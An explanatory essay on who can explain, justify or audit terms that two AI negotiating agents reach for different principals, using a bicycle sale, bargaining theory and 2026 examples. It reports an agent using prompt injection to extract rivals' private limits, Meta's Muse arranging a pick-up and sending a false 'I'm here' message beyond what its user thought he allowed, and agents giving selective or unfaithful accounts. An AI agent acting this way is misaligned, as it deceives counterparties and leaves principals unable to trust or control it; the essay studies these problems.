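# Who explains an outcome that two AI agents negotiated for different principals

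## What does it mean for two AI agents to settle a matter for two principals?

An AI agent is software that takes in information, reasons about it and acts on its own towards a goal somebody has given it. People and companies have begun to let these agents bargain for them, over the price of a second-hand car or the terms of a supply contract, and sometimes the other side uses one too. The two agents exchange messages until they agree on terms or give up, then report back. Each side may then want to know why the terms came out as they did.

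The owner of a used bicycle will accept no less than $40, and a buyer will pay no more than $80. Each tells their own AI agent their limit, and neither agent learns the other side's limit. The seller's agent asks for $65, the buyer's agent offers $45, and after three more messages they agree on $52.

The seller and the buyer here are the *principals*. A principal is the person or organisation that an agent negotiates for and that the result binds. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economics paper on markets with AI agents, uses the word for anyone who deploys an agent, whether a firm or a consumer. Economists and lawyers used the terms "principal" and "agent" long before agents could be software, when the agent was a broker or an attorney. For the seller, the buyer and the buyer's agent together are the *counterparty*.

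The $40 and the $80 are *reservation values*, the worst terms each principal would accept rather than have no deal. The prices between them form the *bargaining range*. Any price inside it leaves both people better off than walking away. If the buyer's limit had been $35, there would have been no range and no sale. A principal's *surplus* is how much better the agreed terms are than its reservation value. At $52, the seller has a surplus of $12 and the buyer has one of $28. At any price *p* in the range, the seller's surplus is *p* − 40 and the buyer's is 80 − *p*. These always add up to $40, so when price is the only open term, haggling only moves money from one principal to the other.

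Most real deals involve more than price. If the seller badly wants the bicycle gone by Friday and the buyer doesn't care about the day, an early pick-up increases the total value the two can share. It also makes the result harder to interpret. In *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the software company Salesforce, buyer and seller agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty, trade-in and delivery date. When the researchers told the agents what the other side cared about most, the seller agents conceded the preferred models, colours and interiors, while the final price moved by less than $1,000. A dealer who looked only at the price would have missed much of what the agent gave up.

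An agent's *mandate* is what its principal has authorised it to do, including its limits and whatever it must ask about first. "Take nothing under $40, and check with me before you give anyone my address" is a mandate. MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else’s* (2026) describes a more elaborate one, from a prototype built by an industry group for business software. In the prototype, a fictional retailer needs 100 tents. Its buying agent has a price it may pay at each volume, a secret ceiling of $94 a tent and a total budget. The agent accepts offers within those limits by itself and holds any others for a person, and a person must approve any payment above $9,100 before it goes out.

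It is hard to decide how often an agent should have to ask for approval. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users of Muse can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. But Meta's executives worried that people who must approve every small step will start to approve by reflex, which gives no protection.

A mandate can also fail to capture what the principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues argue that this happens because people cannot put all their preferences into words and because an agent can misread the words it gets. They expect the second problem to shrink as models improve and the first to persist. The seller who typed "$40 minimum" forgot to mention Friday and may have chosen the $40 carelessly. If so, the $12 surplus is less meaningful, because it is calculated from that minimum.

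### Explaining, justifying and auditing a price

Suppose the seller asks, "Why only $52?" This could be a request for an *explanation*, an account of why these terms came about rather than others. The agent might answer that the buyer's agent opened at $45 and came up to $52, that no other buyer had made an offer, and that it accepted because $52 was comfortably above the seller's minimum. A complete explanation would also include the fact that the buyer was willing to pay $80, which the seller's agent doesn't know.

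Or the seller may want a *justification*, which is an argument that the terms meet a standard the seller accepts. An example is "Bicycles like yours sold for $50 to $55 in this town last month." Somebody who had never seen the negotiation could offer this argument, since it concerns only the price and not how the agents reached it. The seller might prefer another standard, such as an equal split of the surplus, by which the price should have been $60 instead of $52.

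A suspicious seller may also want an *audit*, a check of the agent's conduct and its account, made from records by someone other than the agent. The auditor would read the *transcript*, the messages and offers the two agents exchanged, to check whether the agent kept the $40 to itself, whether it asked when its mandate required it to, and whether the account it gave the seller matches the messages it sent.

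People confuse these because one sentence can seem to cover them all. "After a tough negotiation I got you a fair price" gives a cause, appeals to a standard, and suggests that the agent behaved well, but the seller can't check any of it.

Answering one of the questions can leave the others open. An agent that accepted the first offer over $40 can explain the price honestly and still have no justification for it. An agent that revealed the $40 in its second message may still, by luck, have reached the going rate, in which case the price is easy to justify but the agent fails its audit.

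The builders of the tent prototype worried about the reverse case, in which the conduct is clean but the price is poor. In their early runs, the buying agent had no competitive supplier to play off against the others. It settled at an average of $91.88 a tent and paid the full $94 in 3 of 20 runs. Every deal was within the mandate. MACH Alliance points out that in such a case the messages verify and the audit trail is complete, but the company has still committed itself to a worse deal than it could have had. Any single run would have looked like a success. The builders saw the weakness only by comparing twenty runs, and the owner of one bicycle has only one deal to examine.

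### Why this is harder than explaining one model

Much of the work on explaining AI decisions deals with a simpler case, such as a bank's model rejecting a loan application. One system made the decision, and the bank holds both the system and the application. If the applicant wants to know whether income was the reason, an engineer can raise the income figure, run the model again and see if the answer changes.

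In the bicycle sale, an engineer can rerun the seller's agent with a firmer instruction, but only as far as its next message. What happens then depends on how the buyer's agent replies, which depends on the $80, the buyer's instructions and whatever model the buyer uses, all of which belong to someone else. The price came out of an exchange between two decision-makers, each with private information.

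The other side's instructions can affect the outcome a good deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then met in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the systematic differences between them came from their instructions. Agents with warmer instructions closed more deals but got less for themselves in those deals, while agents with more dominant instructions got more when they closed. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then, and the size of these effects may not carry over to the agents of late 2026, but instructions should still affect outcomes. If the buyer wrote "be firm", that may be part of the reason for the $52, and the seller's agent never sees that instruction.

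Some entrants did more than bargain firmly. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), which covers the same research, describes a high-scoring agent called "Inject+Voss". It used prompt injection, which is text placed in a message so that the receiving model treats it as an instruction, to get opposing agents to reveal their private positions. The principal of an agent that fell for this would see a low price and would learn why only by reading the messages closely.

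Even a close reading of the messages may not show why an agent gave way in a negotiation, because the agent may never have written it down. In a separate set of 4,400 simulations, Venkit and colleagues placed one or two persuader agents in a simulated social network of other agents. Fewer than 0.2% of the agents' messages openly admitted a change of mind, although the researchers' probes showed that the agents' choices had shifted. This evidence is only suggestive, because a social network is very different from a sale.

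An outcome can also have a cause that is not part of either agent's reasoning. The tent buyer negotiated with several suppliers at once, under a rule that it could not accept any offer until every supplier had given a final answer. In the standard run, the rule let it take one supplier's $91.68 over another's $92.24. Without the rule, the order goes to whichever supplier replies first. Nothing crashes, the supplier is genuine and the price is within the mandate, but MACH Alliance writes that the company "simply paid more, and the reason was network timing". Neither side's agent could have given that reason from the messages alone.

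The last difference is that two people have a claim to an explanation of the bicycle's price, while a refused loan has only one applicant waiting for an explanation. Each extra dollar the seller gets costs the buyer a dollar. The buyer would be glad to hear "I got it for $28 less than you were ready to pay", but the seller would be infuriated to overhear it. The fullest explanation of the price would include both reservation values, but each principal has a motive to hide its own, especially if the two may deal again.

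### Where agents negotiate in late 2026

Most commercial examples so far have an AI agent on one side and people on the other. The oldest are in procurement, companies' buying from their suppliers. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Walmart began using negotiating software from Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its human negotiators could not have handled one by one. PYMNTS reported that by July 2026 Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were running AI negotiators at scale and signing binding terms. Walmart's software was built to bargain with suppliers' own staff, and a large buyer's use of an agent does not mean that its suppliers have one.

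Negotiating agents appeal to companies partly because they can bargain over purchases that nobody bargained over before. In *a16z对话*, a Chinese-language report of a podcast interview from October 2026, 鲍 quotes Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio. Keil said that large companies used to accept purchases under $50,000 without bargaining because they lacked the staff, so even a mediocre negotiating agent is better than none. He also said that no customer trusts a fully autonomous negotiator on the first day. Lio's agent at first proposes each move for a person to approve, and as customers come to trust it, they widen its mandate from thousands of dollars to tens and then hundreds of thousands. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but widening the mandate gradually is a sensible way to hand over authority.

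Consumer agents arrived in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and its *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that the agent will negotiate for users, for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill. OpenAI unveiled its personal agents, Dots, on 29 September (Capelouto, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, 2026). Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent, according to Meta figures in NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026), and shopping was the most common use. One retired user in Houston had Muse cancel one subscription by phone and bargain down another, which saved about $500 a year. Surveys find that shoppers would still rather handle the final payment themselves.

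Negotiations with agents on both sides are rarer, and most of the public evidence about them comes from experiments and prototypes. In 2023, companies began testing AI agents that negotiate legal contracts with each other. The competition, the car-sale study and the tent prototype all had agents on both sides, and in an experiment called Project Deal, agents traded people's real belongings. Engineers have also designed messages that automated vehicles could use to agree on a manoeuvre, such as which one merges first. The two-sided case may soon become less rare, because millions of people have personal agents and sellers are deploying their own.

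The closest public case to the bicycle example is the sale of a keyboard. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Muse made a deal with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pick-up. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, but Robb wasn't there. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) notes that he learned of the visit only afterwards, from Muse. When that article was written, nobody could yet tell whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

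The answer depended on what Robb had authorized Muse to do. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb had given Muse the address as a pick-up location and had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He assumed it would still ask before it accepted an offer or invited anyone over. Meta reviewed the activity and found "no breach of privacy controls". Both accounts can be true, because Muse stayed within the permission the software had stored but went well beyond the one Robb thought he had given. A check against the stored permission alone will pass an agent even if it told a buyer something false.

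At least one company held all the records of Muse's conduct, and the buyer was a person who could describe what had happened at the door. If the buyer had also sent an agent, part of the explanation for the price would have been in the instructions and records of a second principal, who would have had no obvious reason to share them.

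## What can one agent know about why the terms came out as they did?

When the seller learns that the bicycle went for $52, they are likely to ask whether the agent stayed within its mandate, why it didn't get more, and why it sold at all when it could have waited for another buyer.

The seller's agent has its mandate, the transcript and its own *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. It doesn't have the buyer's limit or instructions, or the reasoning trace of the buyer's agent. The seller may not even see their own agent's trace. In the negotiations in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), the researchers log each agent's private reasoning, but the agent's own user never sees it.

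The question about the mandate is the easiest to answer. The agent compares $52 with the $40 minimum and searches the transcript for the seller's address. A mandate can be ambiguous, as Matt Robb found when Muse sold his keyboard, but knowing the buyer's secrets wouldn't clarify what the seller meant. The other two questions are harder because they are about things that didn't happen.

### Why this price rather than another

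People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *rather than something else*. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy and the social sciences, and he counts this among the major findings that most AI researchers had missed. Such an explanation is *contrastive*. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative the questioner had in mind the *foil*.

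The right answer depends on the foil. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door shut, but a bad one if it was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

Lipton's rule is that a contrastive answer must point to a difference between the two cases. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) illustrates this with a program that identifies birds. If someone asks why the program didn't label a bird a magpie, mentioning its beak and feathers doesn't help, because magpies have those too. The magpie's white colouring is a better answer. Lipton argued that one can explain a difference properly without knowing every cause of what happened, which helps an explainer with limited knowledge.

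How much this helps the seller's agent depends on the foil. The agent can explain why there was a sale rather than no sale, because it could have refused the $52 on its own. Its reasons for accepting were that the price was $12 above the minimum and nobody else had made an offer. It can explain just as easily why the price was $52 rather than $45, because it turned $45 down.

The seller's agent can only partly explain why the price was $52 rather than $60, because a sale at $60 needed both agents' consent. It can report that it accepted $52 when it could have asked again for more, but not what the buyer's agent would have done next. In general, an agent can explain why it passed up an outcome it could have brought about alone, but it can explain only its own part in why an outcome that needed the other side's agreement didn't happen.

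The seller may not be satisfied with half an explanation. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) analysed 398 explanation dialogues from sources such as press interviews, court transcripts and chatbot conversations, and found that people switch back and forth between asking for an explanation and disputing it. An agent that tells the seller the buyer wouldn't go higher should therefore expect to be asked how it knows.

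### One transcript, two possible buyers

Suppose that after opening offers of $65 and $45, the seller's agent came down to $58, the buyer's agent offered $52, and the seller's agent accepted.

The transcript doesn't show whether the seller's agent did superbly or gave up early. The buyer in the example had a limit of $80, but a buyer with a limit of $52 could have produced the same transcript. If the limit was $52, the agent got the best possible price and all of the available surplus. If it was $80, the agent got $12 of a possible $40, and one more message might have earned the seller more.

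"They wouldn't go higher" is therefore an inference. An agent that owes its principal *candour*, a duty to tell the truth about the negotiation, must present it as an inference.

Some inferences are better than others, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what a good one needs. Say the seller's agent starts out thinking that limits of $52 and $80 are equally likely. It asks for $58 and the buyer's agent replies with $52. Suppose a buyer with the lower limit would send that reply 90% of the time, while a buyer with the higher limit would do so only 30% of the time, because it would often just pay the $58. Then the probability that the limit is $52 rises from 50% to

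(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

Now suppose the buyer with $80 to spend had instructed their agent to "be firm", so that the agent would also reply with $52 in 90% of cases. The same calculation then gives 50%, so the reply is no evidence either way. The estimate depends on how the buyer's agent bargains, which the seller's agent also has to guess.

Even the conclusion that the buyer was willing to pay *at least* $52 assumes that the buyer's agent respected its own limit. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports a negotiation between two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 in which the buyer's agent did not. The item was worth $41.40 to the buyer. The buyer's agent first wrote that it could offer $32 "given my valuation", which might suggest a limit near $32. Three messages into the bargaining, the seller's agent proposed $55, and the buyer's agent accepted. A seller's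 agent that trusted the acceptance would put the limit at $55 or more. But in its private reasoning for that move, the buyer's agent had worked out that it would lose $13.60 and should reject the offer. A safeguard in the experiment blocked the trade, but a marketplace might not have one.

The explanation "they wouldn't go higher" may also give the wrong cause. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents bargain over ten terms of a car sale and gave each side randomly drawn preferences. The final agreements correlated much more closely with the first price anyone proposed than with what the two sides valued. The correlation doesn't prove that the first price caused the outcome, and the models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025. But if bicycle agents behave the same way, the best answer to "Why not $60?" might be "Because I opened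 at $65 instead of $75". The seller's agent would then be wrong to blame the buyer's limit, which it can't see, for the effect of its own opening offer, which is in the transcript.

### Would a smarter agent know more?

A better negotiator would draw better conclusions from the same messages, but only up to a point. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test that can find that point. It put 13 agents through the same 1,800 simulated price negotiations. The researchers wrote the software on the other side, so they knew its limit, urgency and bargaining style, but they didn't tell the agents. The strongest models closed nearly all the deals they could, yet they differed in how accurate their stated beliefs about the other side were.

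The researchers then compare an agent's performance under three conditions: with the messages alone, with the messages and the exact probabilities a perfect reasoner would infer from them, and with the hidden facts. If the agent does better with the probabilities, it had been reasoning badly from the messages. Any further gain from learning the facts measures what it lost to uncertainty that perfect reasoning could not have removed. Any remaining gap to the best possible play comes from using correct information poorly.

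Outside the laboratory, the seller's agent can't even calculate the perfect reasoner's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues can, because they wrote the rules by which the simulated counterparty makes its offers. In some versions, those offers depend mainly on the counterparty's hidden situation, so an agent can learn a good deal from them. In others, they mostly react to the tested agent's own last moves, so the same offers reveal much less about the limit. A real seller's agent doesn't know which kind of counterparty it faces.

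Reading the other side's remarks as well as its offers helps only if the remarks are honest. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) combines offers and conversation to estimate what opponents care about, but it assumes that opponents speak sincerely and leaves the estimation of reservation values to future work. A buyer's agent has reason to write "That's my absolute maximum" whether or not it's true.

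Researchers on automated negotiation have long treated this opacity as a goal. *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) argued that an agent should be predictable to its user, who otherwise won't trust it, but that predictability towards the opponent "can be disastrous" because the opponent can exploit it. The paper even recommended unpredictable behaviour as a tactic, provided the agent explains the consequences clearly to its user. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) took up the point and called for agents that explain their beliefs and quantify their uncertainty. Both papers argue for the principle without testing it. It is plausible, though, and if the buyer's agent follows it, the seller's agent faces an opponent built to be hard to read. Better models on both sides would then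 leave much of the gap in place.

### What the agent can prove, estimate and not know

The statements an agent might make about the sale fall into three classes, according to what stands behind them.

| The agent can | Example from the bicycle sale | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Prove it from the record | "The buyer's agent offered $45 and then $52." | The transcript and the mandate |
| Estimate it, with stated uncertainty | "The buyer might have paid $55." | The pattern of offers, any similar sales, and a guess about how the other agent bargains |
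| Not know it | "The buyer had told their agent to be firm." | Nothing, unless the buyer's side discloses it |

The buyer's limit belongs partly in two of these rows. The agent can estimate a range for it, but can't know the figure.

An agent's reasons for its own choices are also hard to establish. If its reasoning trace contains the sentence "I accepted because $52 was well above your minimum", that proves only that the agent wrote the sentence, not that this was why it accepted. In the $55 negotiation, the buyer's agent wrote that it should reject the offer and then accepted it, so an agent's written reasons may not match its actions. How far to trust such traces is an open question about records in general, and until it is answered, the safe wording is "my notes give this reason".

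With the classes kept apart, an account to the seller could read like this:

> I sold the bicycle for $52, which is $12 more than your minimum. I asked for $65, the buyer's agent offered $45, I came down to $58, it offered $52 and I accepted. I didn't reveal your minimum or your address, and nobody else had made an offer. You can check all of this against your instructions and the messages. My notes from just before I accepted give as reasons that the price was well above your minimum and that there was no other buyer. I could have asked for more instead of accepting. I guess there was about a one-in-three chance of getting $55, but I have only this one conversation to go on and I'm assuming that the buyer's agent haggles in an ordinary way, so the true chance could be much higher or lower. Asking again might also have lost the sale. I don't know the most the buyer would have paid, which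 could have been $52 or a good deal more. I also don't know what instructions the buyer gave, so I can't tell you why their agent stopped at $52.

This account is longer than "I got you the best price I could", and most sellers would probably like it less. Miller's review reports that people find causal explanations more satisfying than probabilistic ones. That makes it tempting to replace "about a one-in-three chance" with "they wouldn't go higher". Miller also notes that the explainer and the listener can have different goals. A system meant to win trust may do better with a convincing explanation than with the most likely one.

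An agent has more reason to leave out the admission in the middle paragraph than any other part. The admission is also the most useful part to the seller, who can then tell the agent to ask once more next time.

### Research on explaining joint decisions

Before language models could bargain, *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019) proposed a research programme on a related problem, how to explain decisions that affect several people with conflicting wishes. In one of its examples, a system suggests that Bob share a taxi with Alice, and Bob is annoyed that she is dropped off first. The system could tell him that the detour adds only five minutes, that he saves $10, that Alice pays $30 and he pays $25, or that Alice has to teach a class at eight and would otherwise be late.

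All of these might be true, but they differ in kind. The price comparison appeals to fairness, and the remark about the class reveals something about Alice that she may not want a stranger to know. In another example, Bob has to teach until four because Alice can't work after two. The researchers ask whether the system should tell him this if they are friends, and whether it should if they have never met. They conclude that an explanation of a joint decision has to consider other people's preferences, fairness, envy and privacy, as well as the technical reasons for the decision.

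Unlike the agents in the bicycle sale, the taxi system makes the decision alone and has both passengers' preferences, so it only has to choose how much to reveal. The seller's agent couldn't reveal the buyer's $80 even if the buyer had no objection, because it never had the figure.

The programme's stated goal of increasing user satisfaction through explanations is also risky to borrow. Kraus and colleagues assume that the system gives only true explanations, but a true explanation can still mislead. In *Explaining Ridesharing*, Zar, Hazon and Azaria (2021) studied the taxi case in a series of experiments with 953 people. First they worked out what a strategic system should tell a perfectly rational passenger about the alternatives to a shared ride, if it may stay silent but may not lie. Such a passenger would suspect that silence hides an unfavourable comparison. Any system with a better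 comparison than the passenger suspects would therefore disclose it, which makes the remaining silences look even worse. Eventually silence implies the worst case, so the system might as well reveal everything.

Zar and colleagues trained a program to pick the explanations that people thought would please customers. For a ride that cost $7.53, full disclosure included that public transport would have cost $2.50. The program left that out and pointed out that a private taxi would have cost 83% more. Participants who read descriptions of the rides and rated them as if they were the passenger were more satisfied with the same rides when they saw the program's selection than when they saw full disclosure. The researchers say that these explanations don't try to explain the system's output. A negotiating agent tuned in the same way could tell the seller about the $12 above the minimum and leave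 out that it accepted without another try, all without writing a false sentence.

A later paper, *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to bargaining because it studies games in which players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. To explain a move, its method holds that move fixed, simulates the next turn many times with the other players acting as they normally would, and averages the result for each player. This shows the user which players the move helps or hurts. A second calculation checks, over many simulated turns, whether two players tend to gain together or at each other's expense.

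Two studies tested these explanations on people. One used the board game Diplomacy and kept the answers of 23 players. The other recruited 33 computer science students and used a three-player game in which GPT-4 agents talk their way out of a robbery charge. In the robbery game, the explanations moved people towards the message with the higher expected payoff in 73% of cases and away from it in 5%.

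To use this method on the bicycle sale, the seller's agent would need a working model of the buyer's agent. It could have a copy of itself play the buyer and see how often the copy paid $60, but the result would depend on the limit and instructions it made up for the copy. Orner and colleagues had a milder form of this problem even with full access to the other players. When they made the language models always choose the most likely words, the simulations sometimes produced outcomes that were improbable under more typical settings. The researchers warn that the resulting explanations can mislead.

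Little research directly addresses how to explain a negotiated agreement to the person it binds. Orner and colleagues called their broader subject understudied in 2024, and believed their explanation methods were the first designed for the games they studied. The bargaining studies of 2026 mostly measure how well agents infer and negotiate, though some researchers have begun to check whether agents misreport to their own principals. A useful experiment would give sellers either a confident account of a sale or one that marks its guesses, and see which group makes better decisions about the next sale. There seems to be no such published study.

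## Can a bargaining rule justify the terms to both principals?

The seller's agent can't fully explain why the price stopped at $52, because some of the causes lie on the buyer's side. But the two principals could agree on a rule before their agents start negotiating, such as "split the surplus equally". If the agents then applied the rule and arrived at $60, each principal could check the price against a rule they had already accepted, without needing to know who conceded what.

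Economists call the search for such a rule *the bargaining problem*. They describe each possible agreement by two numbers, one for each principal's gain, and also specify what each would get without a deal. Given the possible agreements and the no-deal outcome, a *bargaining rule* picks one agreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that a rule can serve as a prediction of what bargainers will do or as a recommendation, like an arbitrator's. Only a rule used as a recommendation could justify a price, though a prediction might help explain it.

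### Nash's rule

The mathematician John Nash didn't start from a formula. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, wrote down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only one solution meets them all. In their textbook form, these conditions, or *axioms*, are:

- *Pareto optimality*: the rule never picks an agreement if another one would make one principal better off without hurting the other.
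- *Symmetry*: if the two principals' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- *Scale invariance*: measuring one principal's gains in different units doesn't change the agreement.
- *Contraction independence*: if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the rule still chooses it.

The only rule that satisfies all four picks the agreement with the largest product of the two surpluses. For the bicycle, that product is (*p* − 40)(80 − *p*), which is 336 at $52 and peaks at 400 at $60. When money measures both sides' gains, as it does here, Nash's rule gives both the same profit.

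The $52 therefore needs another defence. One option is to drop symmetry and give the seller a weight *w* and the buyer 1 − *w*, which Kıbrıs describes as their bargaining power. The rule then picks the price *p* that maximises (*p* − 40)^*w* × (80 − *p*)^(1 − *w*), which is 40 + 40*w*. A weight of 0.3 for the seller gives $52. But a suitable weight can produce any price in the range, so a weight chosen after the sale can't justify the price.

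Another defence is that the seller was afraid of losing the sale. Suppose the seller's satisfaction grows only with the square root of their surplus, so that the first few dollars matter most. Nash's rule then gives a price of $53.33. Kıbrıs reports the general result that, under Nash's rule, a bargainer does better when the other side is more averse to risk. That may be how bargaining works, but the seller could reasonably object to getting $6.67 less because they were afraid.

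A price of $52 would meet a looser standard. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tests AI agents on 160 negotiation tasks and counts an agreement as both fair and efficient if it wastes almost none of the available surplus and the two sides' shares multiply to at least 0.20. An equal split scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the bicycle sale scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Even by this standard, Claude reached a fair and efficient agreement in only 8.5% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 8.1%, though they reached efficient agreements in 21.2% and 14.5%. The researchers chose the 0.20 cut-off themselves, and a seller who had expected an equal split might not accept it.

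Nash's rule also requires information that the two agents don't have. Nash assumed that the bargainers are equally skilled and that each has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". In the bicycle sale, neither agent can calculate the $60, because neither knows both limits.

### When two respectable rules disagree

The best-known rules all allow $60 for the bicycle, but they can select different outcomes when one side can't compensate the other with money. Suppose a club will lend a bicycle to Ana and Ben if their agents agree on who has it when, but forbids payments between them. Each divides 100 points between weekdays and weekends to show how much having the bicycle then matters. Ana commutes, so she puts 80 on weekdays and 20 on weekends. Ben puts 40 on weekdays and 60 on weekends. Without an agreement, neither gets the bicycle and their scores are (0, 0).

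If Ben has the bicycle all the time, Ana gets 0 points and Ben gets 100, written (0, 100). Giving Ana the weekdays results in (80, 60), and giving her the weekends as well results in (100, 0). Since they can also split the weekdays or the weekends, every point on the straight lines from (0, 100) to (80, 60) and from (80, 60) to (100, 0) is possible. These two lines are the *frontier*, the agreements where neither can gain points without the other losing some.

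Nash's rule picks (80, 60), where the product is 4,800. Up to that outcome, Ana gains two points for each point Ben gives up, but beyond it she gains only a third of a point.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from a different set of four axioms. Under their rule, each side gets the same fraction of the most it could get from any deal the other would accept, and that fraction is as large as possible. Ana and Ben each have a maximum of 100, so they must end up with equal points. On the first line, Ben has 100 − *a*/2 points when Ana has *a*, so their points are equal when *a* is about 66.7. Ana would have the bicycle on five weekdays out of six, and Ben would have it the rest of the time.

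Ana can cite Nash for the schedule she prefers, and Ben can cite Kalai and Smorodinsky for his. Each also has an argument against the other's rule.

Ben can object that Nash's rule may hurt someone when new options appear. Suppose the club at first offered only three schedules: everything to Ana, everything to Ben, or seven weekdays in eight to Ana and the rest to Ben, which is worth (70, 65). They could also toss a coin between schedules. Nash's rule would pick (70, 65). If the club then added the (80, 60) schedule, Nash's rule would switch to it, and Ben would lose 5 points. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with an axiom that rules this out.

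Ana can reply that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule depends on options nobody would have taken. Suppose the club limits Ben to half of the weekdays. The (66.7, 66.7) schedule is still available, but the most Ben could get falls from 100 to 80. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives about (76.9, 61.5), while Nash's rule stays at (80, 60).

Evidence about people's preferences slightly favours Ben. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) notes that Nash's rule tends to react more strongly to one player's bargaining advantage, and cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. But Ana isn't bound by what most people prefer. Kıbrıs points out that different applications may call for different axioms, which leaves the choice to the principals. If they choose after seeing the numbers, each will pick the rule that helps them, so a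 rule is much more convincing to both if they adopt it before they know whom it will favour.

Both rules also ignore how the agents behaved. They use only the possible gains, so two negotiations with the same possible gains get the same answer, even if an agent lied in one. Conduct can differ greatly. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents built on GPT-4o could earn as much as people, but by making concessions to win acceptance, whereas people tended to trade within limits of fairness.

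### Deriving an outcome from principles

People may find it easier to agree on a few principles than on a formula. Boixel and Endriss (2020) apply this idea to group votes in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*. Their program takes the voters' rankings, a proposed winner and a list of principles, and looks for a proof that the principles require that winner. They define a justification as "Normative Principles + Explanation".

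In one example, two people rank option *a* above *b* above *c*, and a third ranks them in reverse. The program can justify *a* as follows. The third person and one of the first two have exactly opposite preferences, so all the options would tie if those two voted alone. The remaining person, voting alone, would choose *a*. If two groups have a winner in common, that option should win when they vote together, so *a* wins.

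The program finds such arguments in six steps:

1. It lists every election that some or all of these voters could hold, and leaves the winners open. Three voters and three options give 342 elections.
2. It writes out what each principle demands in each election.
3. It adds the opposite of what it wants to prove, namely that *a* is not the sole winner.
4. A solver checks whether all these demands can hold together. If they can, the principles don't force *a*, and the program reports that it has no justification.
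5. If they can't, the solver looks for a minimal conflict, a set of demands that clash but would stop clashing if any one of them were gone. Apart from the assumption added in step 3, these demands are the explanation.
6. The program checks that at least one voting rule satisfies all the principles it used. Contradictory principles could "prove" any winner, so if the check fails, it goes back to step 5 and tries another conflict.

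Boixel and Endriss prove that the same principles can never justify two different outcomes for the same rankings. Ana and Ben's problem is that different principles can. The program was also slow, taking 5 to 30 minutes for three voters and three options. Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022) later developed a method fast enough for decisions of practical interest, described in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*.

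The voting principles are little help in setting a price. The seller ranks every higher price above every lower one and the buyer does the reverse, so their preferences cancel out and all prices tie. More generally, Kıbrıs reports a proof by Lloyd Shapley that a two-person rule using only rankings must either always favour the same person or always choose no deal. A bargaining rule therefore has to take into account how much each side gains.

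The step-by-step form of argument does carry over. Nash's own proof, applied to Ana and Ben, gives a justification for the (80, 60) schedule:

1. Divide Ana's points by 80 and Ben's by 60. By scale invariance, this changes nothing important. The schedule is now worth (1, 1).
2. No possible schedule now gives the two of them a total above 2.
3. Imagine that they could divide a total of 2 in any way they liked. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, they should take (1, 1).
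4. The real schedules are only some of these imagined ones, but they include (1, 1). By contraction independence, Ana and Ben should still take it.

This is more useful to Ben than the instruction to maximise a product, because he can see that the step he rejects is the last one. He might also dislike the third step, which asks him to imagine deals that don't exist. Boixel and Endriss excluded a similar device from their explanations. They didn't let the program add hypothetical voters, because such arguments have little intuitive appeal.

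The survey *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) describes an extension to matching problems that justifies only the part of an outcome that concerns one participant. A principal could then avoid reading about everyone else's affairs. This would help less with the bicycle, because the buyer's and seller's parts of the outcome are the same $52.

### When a missed deal is nobody's fault

Agents with private limits will sometimes fail to make a deal that would have helped both principals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that some such failures are unavoidable, so a missed deal does not necessarily mean that either agent blundered.

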